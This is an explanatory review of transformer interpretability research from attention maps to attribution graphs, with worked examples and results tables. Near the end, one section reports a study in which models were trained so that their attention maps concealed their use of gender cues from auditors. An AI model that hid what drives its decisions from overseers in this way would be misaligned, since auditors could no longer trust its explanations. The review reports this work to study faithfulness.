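# Transformer interpretability from attention maps to attribution graphs, 2017 to 2026

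## Transformers, kinds of evidence and ways to measure a lag

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually text, by moving information directly between positions in it. A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network does some task well. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer as a machine translation system in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Earlier translation networks worked through a sentence one step at a time and added attention to that process. The transformer dropped the step-by-step processing and kept attention. Today's large language models use the same basic design.

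Interpretability is the attempt to explain how a trained network arrives at its outputs. Anyone who has the weights can write down every multiplication the network performs. But training, not a programmer, produced the rules that those multiplications carry out, and the rules come as millions or billions of unlabelled numbers. Since 2017, the field has mostly consisted of some people attaching meanings to those numbers and others checking whether the meanings are correct.

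### From text to prediction

GPT-type language models use one half of the 2017 design, the decoder, which predicts the next token. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. The 2017 English–German system had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. Each token in the vocabulary has its own embedding, a list of numbers (512 in the 2017 base model) that represents it inside the network. Attention alone ignores word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added to each embedding a second list of numbers that encodes the token's position.

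The resulting vector passes through a stack of layers, six in the 2017 decoder. Each layer of a GPT-type model makes two additions to it. The first comes from the attention heads, parallel units that carry information from earlier positions to the current one. The second comes from a feed-forward block, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) puts the whole update in one line, leaving out some normalisation steps:

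new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream.

The hidden units of the MLP block are its neurons, and the 2017 model had 2,048 of them in each layer. Each neuron compares the incoming vector with a stored pattern and produces a number that is larger when the match is better. In the 2017 version, negative results become zero. The neuron then multiplies its stored output vector by this number and adds the result to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the stored patterns as pattern detectors over the input. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model that is small by present standards, has 307,200 neurons, so reading them one at a time would take a lot of work.

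After the last layer, one more matrix of weights converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. The software then takes the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

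Every head and every MLP block only adds to the running vector. As Ferrando and colleagues explain, this makes each logit a sum of direct contributions from the individual components, provided the scale of the normalisation steps is held fixed. A researcher can therefore calculate how much one head directly raised or lowered the score of "Paris". This calculation leaves out the head's indirect effects, which come from changing the input to later layers. Much of the later work concerns those effects.

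### One attention calculation

A head turns the vector at each position into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query with the key of each token it can attend to, and the results set the proportions in which it mixes the values. Vaswani and colleagues wrote this as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values as rows, and dₖ is the length of a key.

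In this example, the three tokens are "The", "cat" and "slept", and an attention head is processing "slept". The numbers are invented, and the keys have length four so that the square root of their length is 2. The query for "slept" is (1, 2, 0, 1).

| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 0, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
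| cat | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| slept | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

The score for "cat" is 1×0 + 2×2 + 0×1 + 1×0 = 4. The three exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives weights that sum to one. An attention weight is thus the share of one token's attention that a head gives to another token. "The" and "cat" have their own, shorter rows because a decoder blocks attention to later positions. It sets those scores to minus infinity, which softmax converts to weights of zero.

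Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ. With the 64-number keys of the 2017 model, scores would typically be around 8 above or below zero, and softmax on scores that large puts nearly all the attention on one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this hurts learning because the gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights, become extremely small. Even in the toy case, "cat" would get 0.87 of the attention without the division.

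The last step uses the values. Suppose they are (10, 0) for "The", (0, 1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "slept". The head's output is the weighted sum, (0.90, 0.91). "The" received only 9% of the attention but supplied all of the first number, 0.90. "Cat" received two thirds of the attention and supplied 0.67 of the second number. "The" therefore contributed more to the output than "cat", despite receiving much less attention. Ferrando and colleagues point out that attention weights alone don't account for the size of the vectors they multiply. The 2021 framework gave separate names to the part of a head that determines where it attends (the QK circuit) and the part that determines what it copies from there (the OV circuit).

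### What would count as understanding

Suppose a language model writes code and sometimes fails to close a bracket. Someone who claims to understand this error could mean any of four things. They may know which input tokens mattered, having deleted tokens one by one and measured how far the probability of a closing bracket fell. They may know the mechanism, such as which heads find the open brackets and which neurons track the nesting depth. They may be able to look at a new piece of code and predict in advance whether the model will make the error. The most modest claim is that they can detect the error as it happens from a measurement inside the network, whether or not they can explain it.

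Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. A method can detect a failure without explaining it. A correct account of one head can also be useless for prediction if five other heads do the same job when that one fails. *Failure by Interference* (2025) studies this error in language models and gives a mechanical explanation. The model has sound mechanisms for balancing brackets, but faulty ones overshadow them.

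A review by Bereska and Gavves (2024), *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, divides the research along similar lines. Behavioural work compares inputs with outputs, which makes it practical for proprietary models whose weights are not public, but it doesn't show the internal process. Attributional work traces an output back to parts of the input. Concept-based work searches the activations, the values that arise inside the network as it runs, for ideas a researcher has chosen in advance. Bereska and Gavves reserve the word "mechanistic" for a complete specification of the computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. Most explanations of a "circuit" fall far short of that standard, since they cover one behaviour on one family of prompts, but they can still be true and useful.

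### The kinds of evidence

The first kind of evidence was observation, in which researchers look for patterns in a head's attention weights or in the texts on which a neuron responds most strongly. Vaswani and colleagues did this in an appendix to the original transformer paper and suggested that attention might make models more interpretable, since the heads seemed to perform different tasks and some followed the grammar of the sentence. Observation can show that a pattern exists, but not that the model's output depends on it.

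Controlled tests address that weakness. A researcher changes the input or substitutes different attention weights, then checks whether the proposed explanation and the prediction change together. Such a test can refute an explanation, but passing it makes the explanation only somewhat more credible and leaves the mechanism unknown.

By multiplying out the model's weight matrices, a researcher can work out what a head will do on any input without sampling. The algebra stays manageable only in very small models, usually with the MLP blocks removed.

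Intervening on trained models is more realistic but lacks that generality. In activation patching, the researcher replaces an internal value with its value from another input and records what happens to the output. If the output changes, it depends on that part of the network, at least for the inputs tried, but this doesn't establish what the part represents. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes that such methods also scale poorly, which is why researchers turned to attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of each replacement with less compute.

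All of this assumes that researchers have chosen sensible parts to study, and neurons often seemed a poor choice. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to apparently unrelated things; Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron active for both cats and cars. One explanation, superposition, is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. In response, researchers use learned decomposition, in which they train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activations from a small number of active units called features. These features are often easier to name than neurons, but the decomposition alone cannot establish whether the original model computes with them.

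Once researchers could identify features, they could follow a single prompt through a large model. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes the best-known case, in which researchers at Anthropic had their model Claude complete a rhyming couplet. They found signs of the rhyme word "rabbit" at the break between the two lines, before Claude had written any of the second. A case study like this can follow one output in great detail, but it doesn't estimate how often the model uses the same route on other prompts.

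The last kind of evidence comes from developers using these tools to assess models that they sell or are about to release. A method can show its usefulness by finding a serious problem. When it finds none, the result is much harder to interpret, because the model may have no fault or the method may have missed it. Outsiders without access to the weights cannot repeat the assessment.

### Four measures of lag

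It is a common complaint that interpretability trails the models people actually use. How true that is depends on the measure.

Calendar lag is the time from a model's public release to the publication of a study of its internals. The capability gap is the difference in size or measured ability between the model studied and the best model deployed when the study is published. Coverage is the share of a model's behaviour or computation that a method accounts for. A finding has practical use if someone has relied on it to repair a fault, issue a warning or decide on a release.

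An invented case shows how much the four measures can differ. A company releases Heron, a model with one billion parameters (weights), on 1 March. A university group publishes a study of its internals on 1 May, so the calendar lag is only two months. By then the best deployed model has 200 billion parameters, so the capability gap, measured by size, is 200-fold. The study explains how Heron closes brackets and accounts for 90% of its behaviour on that task, but closing brackets makes up only 1% of what Heron writes, so overall coverage is 0.9%. Within a week, the company uses the finding to fix a bug in its code editor. Someone could use correct figures from this case to argue either that the field has caught up or that it is hopelessly behind.

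Coverage is the hardest of these to define, because it depends on what one counts. In 2023 Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Cammarata, now at the startup Goodfire and using modern AI tools, estimates that about 70% of the neurons in a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, the Hindustan Times reports in *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. His preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model, is near 90%, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. That is a percentage of "neuron poles", the two directions in which a neuron can respond.

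The GPT-2 XL comparison involves the same network in 2023 and 2026. The tools and the theory of what a neuron's meaning might look like improved, but the standard for success may also have changed. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi admired the work but warned that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Naming 70% of the neurons would also not mean explaining 70% of the network's behaviour, because neurons produce behaviour in combination.

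The table gives the stages in order of date. They overlap, and the newest entry is in part a return to the oldest method.

| Date | Stage | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Vaswani and colleagues publish the transformer and print attention maps | Observation |
| 2019 | Researchers dispute whether attention weights explain predictions | Controlled tests |
| 2021 | A mathematical framework describes small transformers without MLP blocks | Derivation from the weights |
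| 2022 | Researchers study induction heads and trace a task circuit in GPT-2 small | Intervention |
| 2023 | Sparse autoencoders extract features from small language models | Learned decomposition |
| 2024 | Anthropic amplifies a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude | Learned decomposition and intervention |
| 2025 | Attribution graphs trace individual prompts through Claude | Case studies of single prompts |
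| 2025–2026 | Developers use internal evidence when they assess their own models | Assessments of deployed models |
| October 2026 | Cammarata argues that most neurons already have one main job | Observation, with AI tools |

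## Reading attention maps, 2017 to 2020

An attention map is a grid or drawing of a head's attention weights, showing how much each token attends to the others. Vaswani and colleagues printed several at the end of their 2017 paper. All came from the fifth of six layers in the encoder, the half of a translation transformer that processes the source sentence. In one, many heads link the verb "making" to the distant words "more difficult", which complete its phrase. In another, two heads focus attention from "its" on very few words, and according to the caption, they appear to help determine what the pronoun refers to.

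Uszkoreit (2017) made a stronger claim for a similar picture in *Transformer*, a post on Google's research blog. The post used two English sentences, one where "it" refers to an animal and one where "it" refers to a street. The two nouns have different genders in French, so a translator has to know which is meant. The transformer translated both sentences correctly, which Google Translate at the time did not. In one head, "it" attended more to the animal in the first sentence and more to the street in the second. Uszkoreit wrote that this "sheds some light on how the network made the decision". *The Illustrated Transformer*, a popular explainer, later described attention as having "baked" part of the representation of "The Animal" into that of "it".

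The picture shows that one head responds to the difference between the sentences. But the encoder had 48 heads, eight in each of six layers, and Uszkoreit did not report what happened to the French translation when this head attended to the wrong noun. The network may have determined the gender somewhere else.

Llion Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, built a visualisation tool that Google released with Tensor2Tensor, its open-source library for training transformers. A user could type "I have three dogs", have the model translate it into German, and browse the attention weights within the English, within the German and between the two. The tool made it easy to look for interesting heads, including for people who had not built the model.

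### How BertViz draws heads and layers

Vig's BertViz tool, described in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019), extended Jones's design to two newer models, GPT-2 and BERT. GPT-2 is a decoder, while BERT, a Google model from 2018, uses the encoder half of the transformer and learns by filling in hidden words, so its tokens can attend in both directions.

The head view, one of three views in BertViz, prints the text twice, in two columns, and draws lines from each attending token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. The colour of a line identifies the head, and a thicker line means a larger attention weight. A user can pick a layer, switch heads on and off, or select a single token. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) shows an example from GPT-2 (layer 4, head 11) in which nearly every line runs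 to the previous token.

The model view shows these drawings as thumbnails in a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. For BERT-Large, the grid has 24 rows and 16 columns, or 384 patterns for one input. Some patterns are recognizable even at this size, such as a cross-hatch, which means that the tokens of one sentence are attending to those of another.

The third view shows where the weights come from by displaying the individual numbers in a query and in each key, their products, the sum of those products and the final softmax. Vig calls the numbers in the query and key vectors neurons, but they are not the MLP neurons described earlier. In one GPT-2 head, attention decreased steadily with distance. The queries were almost the same for every token after the first, so the pattern hardly depended on the words. A few positions in the vectors seemed to produce most of the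 pattern.

Vig also used the tool to look for bias. When GPT-2 continued a sentence about a doctor questioning a nurse, it treated "She" as the nurse and "He" as the doctor. In one head, "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor". Vig presented this head as a possible source of bias, which makes it worth testing.

### What 144 heads in BERT attend to

A pattern in the attention map of a single sentence may be due to chance, so Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) used counts over many passages in *What Does BERT Look At?*. They ran 1,000 random Wikipedia passages through BERT-base and collected the attention weights from all 144 heads (12 in each of 12 layers).

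Four heads put more than half their attention, on average, on the previous token, and five did the same for the next token. Some heads in the lower layers spread their attention so widely that usually no single word got more than 10%, so their output is roughly an average of the whole passage.

To look for grammar in attention heads, Clark and colleagues treated each head as a very crude parser. For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction, then compared these predictions with linguists' annotations of Wall Street Journal text. They also needed a baseline that didn't use BERT. Determiners such as "the" often come right before their noun, so a rule that always picks the next word will frequently be right. The last column gives the best rule of this kind for each relation.

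| Relation | Layer-head | Accuracy of head | Best fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and verb | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Possessor and noun | 7-6 | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Preposition and its object | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject and verb | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Verb and particle ("give up") | 6-7 | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| Noun modifying a noun | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
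| All relations | 7-6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The highest accuracy, 99.1%, is among the less interesting results because a rule about word order reaches 91.4%. Head 8-10 is much better evidence because it beats the corresponding rule for finding direct objects by almost 47 percentage points, although nobody trained BERT for that task. No single head did well at grammar as a whole. Clark and colleagues also found that head 5-4 correctly linked mentions of the same person or thing 65% of the time, compared with 52% for matching the mentions' main words and 69% for a small set of hand-written rules.

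Clark and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to combine all the heads, using standard word embeddings to decide how much weight to give each head for each word. It identified the governing word correctly for 77% of words. The same method reached only 30% on a BERT with random weights above its embeddings, so the grammatical information in the maps came from training. This doesn't mean that BERT uses that information to fill in a hidden word. They acknowledged this, but they wanted to know what the model had learned, so they were interested in heads that had learned a grammatical relation even if some predictions didn't depend on them.

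### Attention to the separator

The strangest result was that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator, a token with no meaning. BERT's input has a separator after each stretch of text, so these passages contained two. In a passage of 128 tokens, evenly spread attention would give them about 1/64 of the total.

Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to the separator tokens serves as a "no-op", an instruction to do nothing, when a head's function doesn't apply to a word. Softmax forces the attention weights to add up to one, so the head still has to put its attention somewhere. In head 8-10, for example, direct objects attended to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator. Clark and colleagues checked their explanation with gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each weight would alter BERT's output. From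 layer 5 upwards, changes in attention to the separator made very little difference. They doubted that BERT was storing a summary of the passage in the separators, because the separators would then have to gather information from the whole text, and they gave over 90% of their own attention to themselves and each other.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, explained how a head can attend heavily to a token but take almost nothing from it. A token's contribution also depends on the size of the vector the head copies, which is why "The" could outweigh "cat" in the earlier worked example. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measured the length of αf(x), where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the vector that the head would copy.

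On the same BERT model and Wikipedia data, the separator's large weights mostly multiplied short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely, −1 when they are opposite and 0 when they are unrelated.) This also explains the gradient result, since the effect of changing α depends on the length of the vector it multiplies. Common words also had shorter vectors but didn't receive noticeably less attention, so BERT reduced their influence in a way that attention maps don't show.

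The correction also improved word alignment, which Kobayashi and colleagues tested by training a German–English translation model and using its attention to pair each English word with a German one. In the best layer, choosing the German word with the largest attention weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, and choosing the one with the longest vector αf(x) reduced this to 25.0%. The older alignment programs fast_align and GIZA++ had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. Both attention results depend on taking the measurements when the English word enters the decoder. When they were taken as the decoder produced the word, the error rates were 47.7% and 41.4%. Length also ignores direction, so two long vectors can both appear important even if they point in opposite directions and cancel out.

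### Why deeper maps mislead

In the first layer, attention to position 3 is attention to the third token. By the fifth layer, the vector at position 3 contains information from many other tokens, so a line to that position in an attention map no longer shows which of them mattered.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured the problem on a six-layer transformer they trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. In this task, the important word is usually known. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model should rely on "key". The model was right 96% of the time, but its attention was nearly uniform above the third layer. They estimated each token's importance by replacing it with a blank and recording the change in the probability of the right answer. The rank correlation between attention and these importance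 scores was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

Their first remedy, attention rollout, traces attention back to the original tokens. It averages the heads in each layer into one matrix, W, and then allows for the residual stream, which carries each position's old vector forward. Rollout assumes that half of each new vector comes from attention and half from the old vector:

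A = 0.5W + 0.5I

where I is the identity matrix (every position attends only to itself). Multiplying the A matrices of successive layers gives the share of each final vector that comes from each input token.

Take a two-layer encoder reading "dogs bark", with invented weights. Each pair below gives the share for "dogs", then the share for "bark".

| Position | W, layer 1 | A, layer 1 | W, layer 2 | A, layer 2 | Rollout |
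|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.70, 0.30) |
| bark | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.50, 0.50) |

Rollout is the layer 2 matrix times the layer 1 matrix. Its top left entry is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70. In the raw layer 2 map, "dogs" gives 80% of its attention to "bark", but rollout attributes 70% of the final vector at "dogs" to the word "dogs". Of that 0.70, 0.54 stayed at the "dogs" position through both layers, while 0.16 moved to "bark" in the first layer and came back in the second.

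The second method, attention flow, treats the same numbers as pipe capacities. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and an algorithm finds the maximum flow between the final vector and each input token. For the final vector at "dogs", the two routes to the word "dogs" carry 0.6 and 0.4, totaling 1.0, and the two routes to "bark" carry 0.1 and 0.4, totaling 0.5. Flow therefore also ranks "dogs" first, but less decisively.

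Both methods did much better than raw attention on the verb task. In the last layer, the correlation with the blanking scores was 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Against importance scores based on gradients, flow did somewhat better (0.61) than rollout (0.54). Abnar and Zuidema also tested DistilBERT, a compressed BERT, on the sentiment of film reviews. There, the last-layer correlations with gradients were too low to be of much use, at 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema warned that they had made simplifying assumptions. Both methods start from raw weights, so they miss the vector sizes that Kobayashi and colleagues measured, and neither follows what the MLP blocks do.

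Attention rollout and attention flow suit GPT-type models even less well. Early tokens in a decoder collect extra attention because every later token can attend to them, and Abnar and Zuidema said this would have to be corrected for first. Flow also requires a lot of computation, which grows with the fourth power of the text's length. *AtMan* (2023) proposed a rival method and judged flow too computationally demanding for large language models. On a question-answering dataset, an adapted form of rollout scored 23.1 for precision in finding the relevant words, against 73.7 for AtMan. AtMan's developers ran that comparison themselves, but the gap is large.

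### Attention maps after 2020

By 2020, studies of attention maps had shown that particular heads in BERT follow grammatical relations, even on text that was not hand-picked to show this, and that large attention weights can carry almost no information. Researchers already disagreed about whether the model's predictions depend on these patterns, and looking at more maps could not settle the question.

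Researchers kept making attention maps anyway. In *AttentionViz*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) plotted the queries and keys from many inputs together, so that one picture shows a head's general patterns. They also applied this to vision transformers, which treat image patches as tokens, and found heads that group patches by hue or brightness. Researchers have found new uses for rollout in these models. *GMAR* (2025) uses gradients to weight heads differently in the rollout, and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies the ordinary version to a model that inspects industrial images. The latter notes that rollout estimates which patches feed the classifier regardless of the predicted class, so the map would be the same whether the model predicted "scratch" or "dent".

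The claims have become more modest since Google's 2017 blog post. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses words such as "influence", but defines them as properties of the rollout calculation and does not claim to track the exact changes in the model's internal vectors. In the early work, researchers studied BERT-base most closely, in June 2019. The leading language model at the time was OpenAI's GPT-2, which Vig said had beaten other models on several benchmarks.

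## Testing whether attention explains a prediction

In the late 2010s, researchers often explained a model's prediction by highlighting the words that received the most attention. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether those words were responsible for the prediction. If they were, attention weights should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance, and moving the attention to different words should change the prediction.

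Jain and Wallace mainly studied a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector, the hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. They trained these networks on ten datasets. For seven, the network chose between two labels, such as whether a film review was positive or negative, whether a post was about hockey or baseball, or whether a hospital summary had a diabetes code. For two, it answered questions about short texts, and for one, it classified whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

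Jain and Wallace compared attention with two measures of a word's importance. The gradient measure estimates how much a small change to the word's input would alter the prediction if the attention weights stayed fixed. The leave-one-out measure is the change in the prediction when the word is deleted. For the comparison they used Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.40 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs and disagree on 30%.

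| Texts | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Averaging model, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences, negative | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Full film reviews, negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Baseball posts | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital summaries, diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The averaging model in the last column processes each word separately before the attention layer, and its attention agreed with the gradients much better than the BiLSTM's did. Jain and Wallace therefore suspected that the BiLSTM's hidden states caused the weaker agreement, since each one can contain information from the whole text, while an attention map shows its weight on a single word. They did not treat the gradient and leave-one-out scores as the truth about importance, but those two measures agreed with each other considerably better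 than attention agreed with either, except on the sentence-pair task.

### Two attention maps for one prediction

For the other test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network and replaced its attention weights. Sometimes shuffling the weights made little difference to the prediction. For each text, they also searched for an adversarial attention distribution, meaning weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by at most 0.01 for the two-label tasks and 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that put weight on entirely different words.

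For many texts, the search came close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the original attention map highlighted "waste" and the adversarial map highlighted "was", but the model's score for positive sentiment was 0.01 with both. The diabetes task was the clearest exception. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the attention changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the summary revealed the diagnosis.

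A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A BiLSTM has read "what a waste", and the final layer gives each hidden state a score, with negative scores indicating a bad review.

| Token | Score of hidden state | Attention map A | Attention map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| what | −3 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| a | −5 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| waste | −4 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Weighted sum | | −4 | −4 |

Both maps give a total of −4, which the logistic function converts to a 1.8% probability that the review is positive. The maps' divergence is 0.53. Map B gives "waste" zero weight, but the prediction stays the same because the network has already mixed information about "waste" into the other two hidden states.

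Without that mixing, the scores might be 0, 0 and −4.4. Map A would still give a probability of about 2%, but map B would give 50%.

Longer texts leave more room to change the attention weights without changing the prediction. To keep this prediction, the weights only have to add up to one and give a weighted sum of −4. Three weights can vary a little and still do both. The full film reviews averaged 179 tokens, so there are usually a great many ways to reach the same prediction.

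### Setting attention weights to zero

Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test of attention in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. They tested only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the hidden states entering the attention layer, not of the original words. They set a weight to zero, scaled up the others to sum to one, and reran the final layer. Their networks sorted Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews.

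Removing the state with the most attention usually had a bigger effect than removing a random one, so the weights contain some information. But the effect was often small. In the recurrent networks that attended to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the most attention left the predicted class unchanged for more than 80% of documents, even though most documents had ten sentences or fewer. This may be partly because several sentences in a document can each reveal its topic.

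Serrano and Smith then removed states one at a time, in order of attention, until the predicted class changed. If the order is a good guide to importance, this should take few removals. They compared it with an order based on gradients. In each of 16 networks that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In networks without this mixing, attention performed about as well as gradients or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's result for the averaging model and makes their suspicion about hidden states more credible.

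### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from adversarial attention. A trained attention layer computes its weights from the text, and the rest of the network has learned to work with those weights. Jain and Wallace had replaced them with new ones chosen separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce the alternatives.

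Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what "explanation" means. Some researchers only require an account that people find plausible, like the reasons a person gives for a past decision without knowing what their brain did. On that definition, a second plausible account does not refute the first, and testing plausibility requires human readers, whom Jain and Wallace had not consulted. Others require a faithful account, which describes how the model actually got from input to output. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that, on this stricter definition, very different attention behind the same prediction would be a problem. They proposed four tests and ran them on BiLSTMs like those Jain and Wallace had used.

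Wiegreffe and Pinter began by giving every word the same weight, to test whether the network needed attention at all. On the news and newsgroup tasks, this hardly changed the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and excluded those two tasks from their other tests. The result weakens some of the original evidence, since shuffling weights that the network doesn't need will naturally have little effect.

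Next, they retrained the same network from eight different random starting points to see how much attention varies without any adversary. Attention was surprisingly stable on the film-review sentences. It varied a lot on summaries of patients without diabetes, so the very different weights Jain and Wallace found for those texts look less remarkable.

Another test used the attention weights from a trained LSTM in a much simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this model too.

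Their last test addressed their own objection to detached weights. They trained a new LSTM to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible, with the loss

difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on changing the attention. The new model has to compute its weights from the text like any other, with one set of parameters for all texts. The table gives the F1 scores.

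| Task | LSTM, learned attention | LSTM, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, LSTM's weights | Simple model, adversarial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Full reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

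Wiegreffe and Pinter found trained adversaries. On full reviews, one had an average divergence of 0.405 from the original attention and an F1 of 0.906. But adversaries with large divergences usually matched the original predictions less accurately than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested, because Jain and Wallace could search for weights for each text separately. The simple model also performed poorly with the adversarial weights, except on anemia, where those weights were closer to the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about which words matter.

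The weights identify words that are useful for the task, but this doesn't show that the LSTM relies on them. The adversarial LSTM whose weights lowered the simple model's score to 0.700 on full reviews still scored 0.905 itself. It could evidently classify reviews well while its attention map highlighted unhelpful words, roughly as Jain and Wallace had warned.

The result may not extend to other kinds of tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the same adversarial training to question answering and sentence-pair tasks, where the training failed to produce different attention.

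### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, considered a developer who wants to mislead an auditor. In one of their tasks, a model reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a surgeon or another kind of physician. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so that words such as "she" and "Mr." became useful clues. They then added a penalty to the training objective:

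penalty = −λ log(1 − a)

where a is the total attention on the gender words. The penalty is 0.69λ when those words get half the attention and approaches zero as their share does.

An ordinary BiLSTM gave the gender words 50.3% of its attention and classified 96.4% of the biographies correctly. When a BiLSTM was trained with the penalty, the gender words received only 0.08% of its attention, and accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A BiLSTM trained on biographies without the gender words reached only 93.3%, so the model trained with the penalty was evidently still using them. In a human study, participants who saw such attention maps wrongly believed that the model ignored gender.

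Keeping attention off the forbidden words lowered accuracy more in another task, where those words were an entire film-review sentence and the only other text was an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia. The BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6% when it learned to keep its attention off the review.

Pruthi and colleagues also found two ways that models got around the penalty. Recurrent connections let information about a forbidden word pass into the hidden states of its neighbours. When the researchers blocked this route, models tended to make the vectors of forbidden words longer, so that a tiny attention weight still had a large effect. Kobayashi and colleagues later found the reverse in ordinary BERT, where the separator gets large attention weights but has little effect because its vectors are short.

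The gender-free attention maps were plausible but not faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to keep such criteria separate when evaluating explanations. They also recommended measuring degrees of faithfulness, because classifying explanations as either faithful or unfaithful may set a standard that no method can meet. On that view, Serrano and Smith's question about how often one ranking beats another is more useful than asking whether attention is explanation.

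### What carries over to transformers

The central experiments mainly used recurrent networks with one attention layer. Replacing the weights in one of BERT-base's 144 heads is not equivalent to replacing all the attention in a BiLSTM classifier. Serrano and Smith warned that multi-head attention might behave differently. Pruthi and colleagues included BERT in their experiments, but they studied what a model can be trained to hide, so their results provide little evidence about ordinary training.

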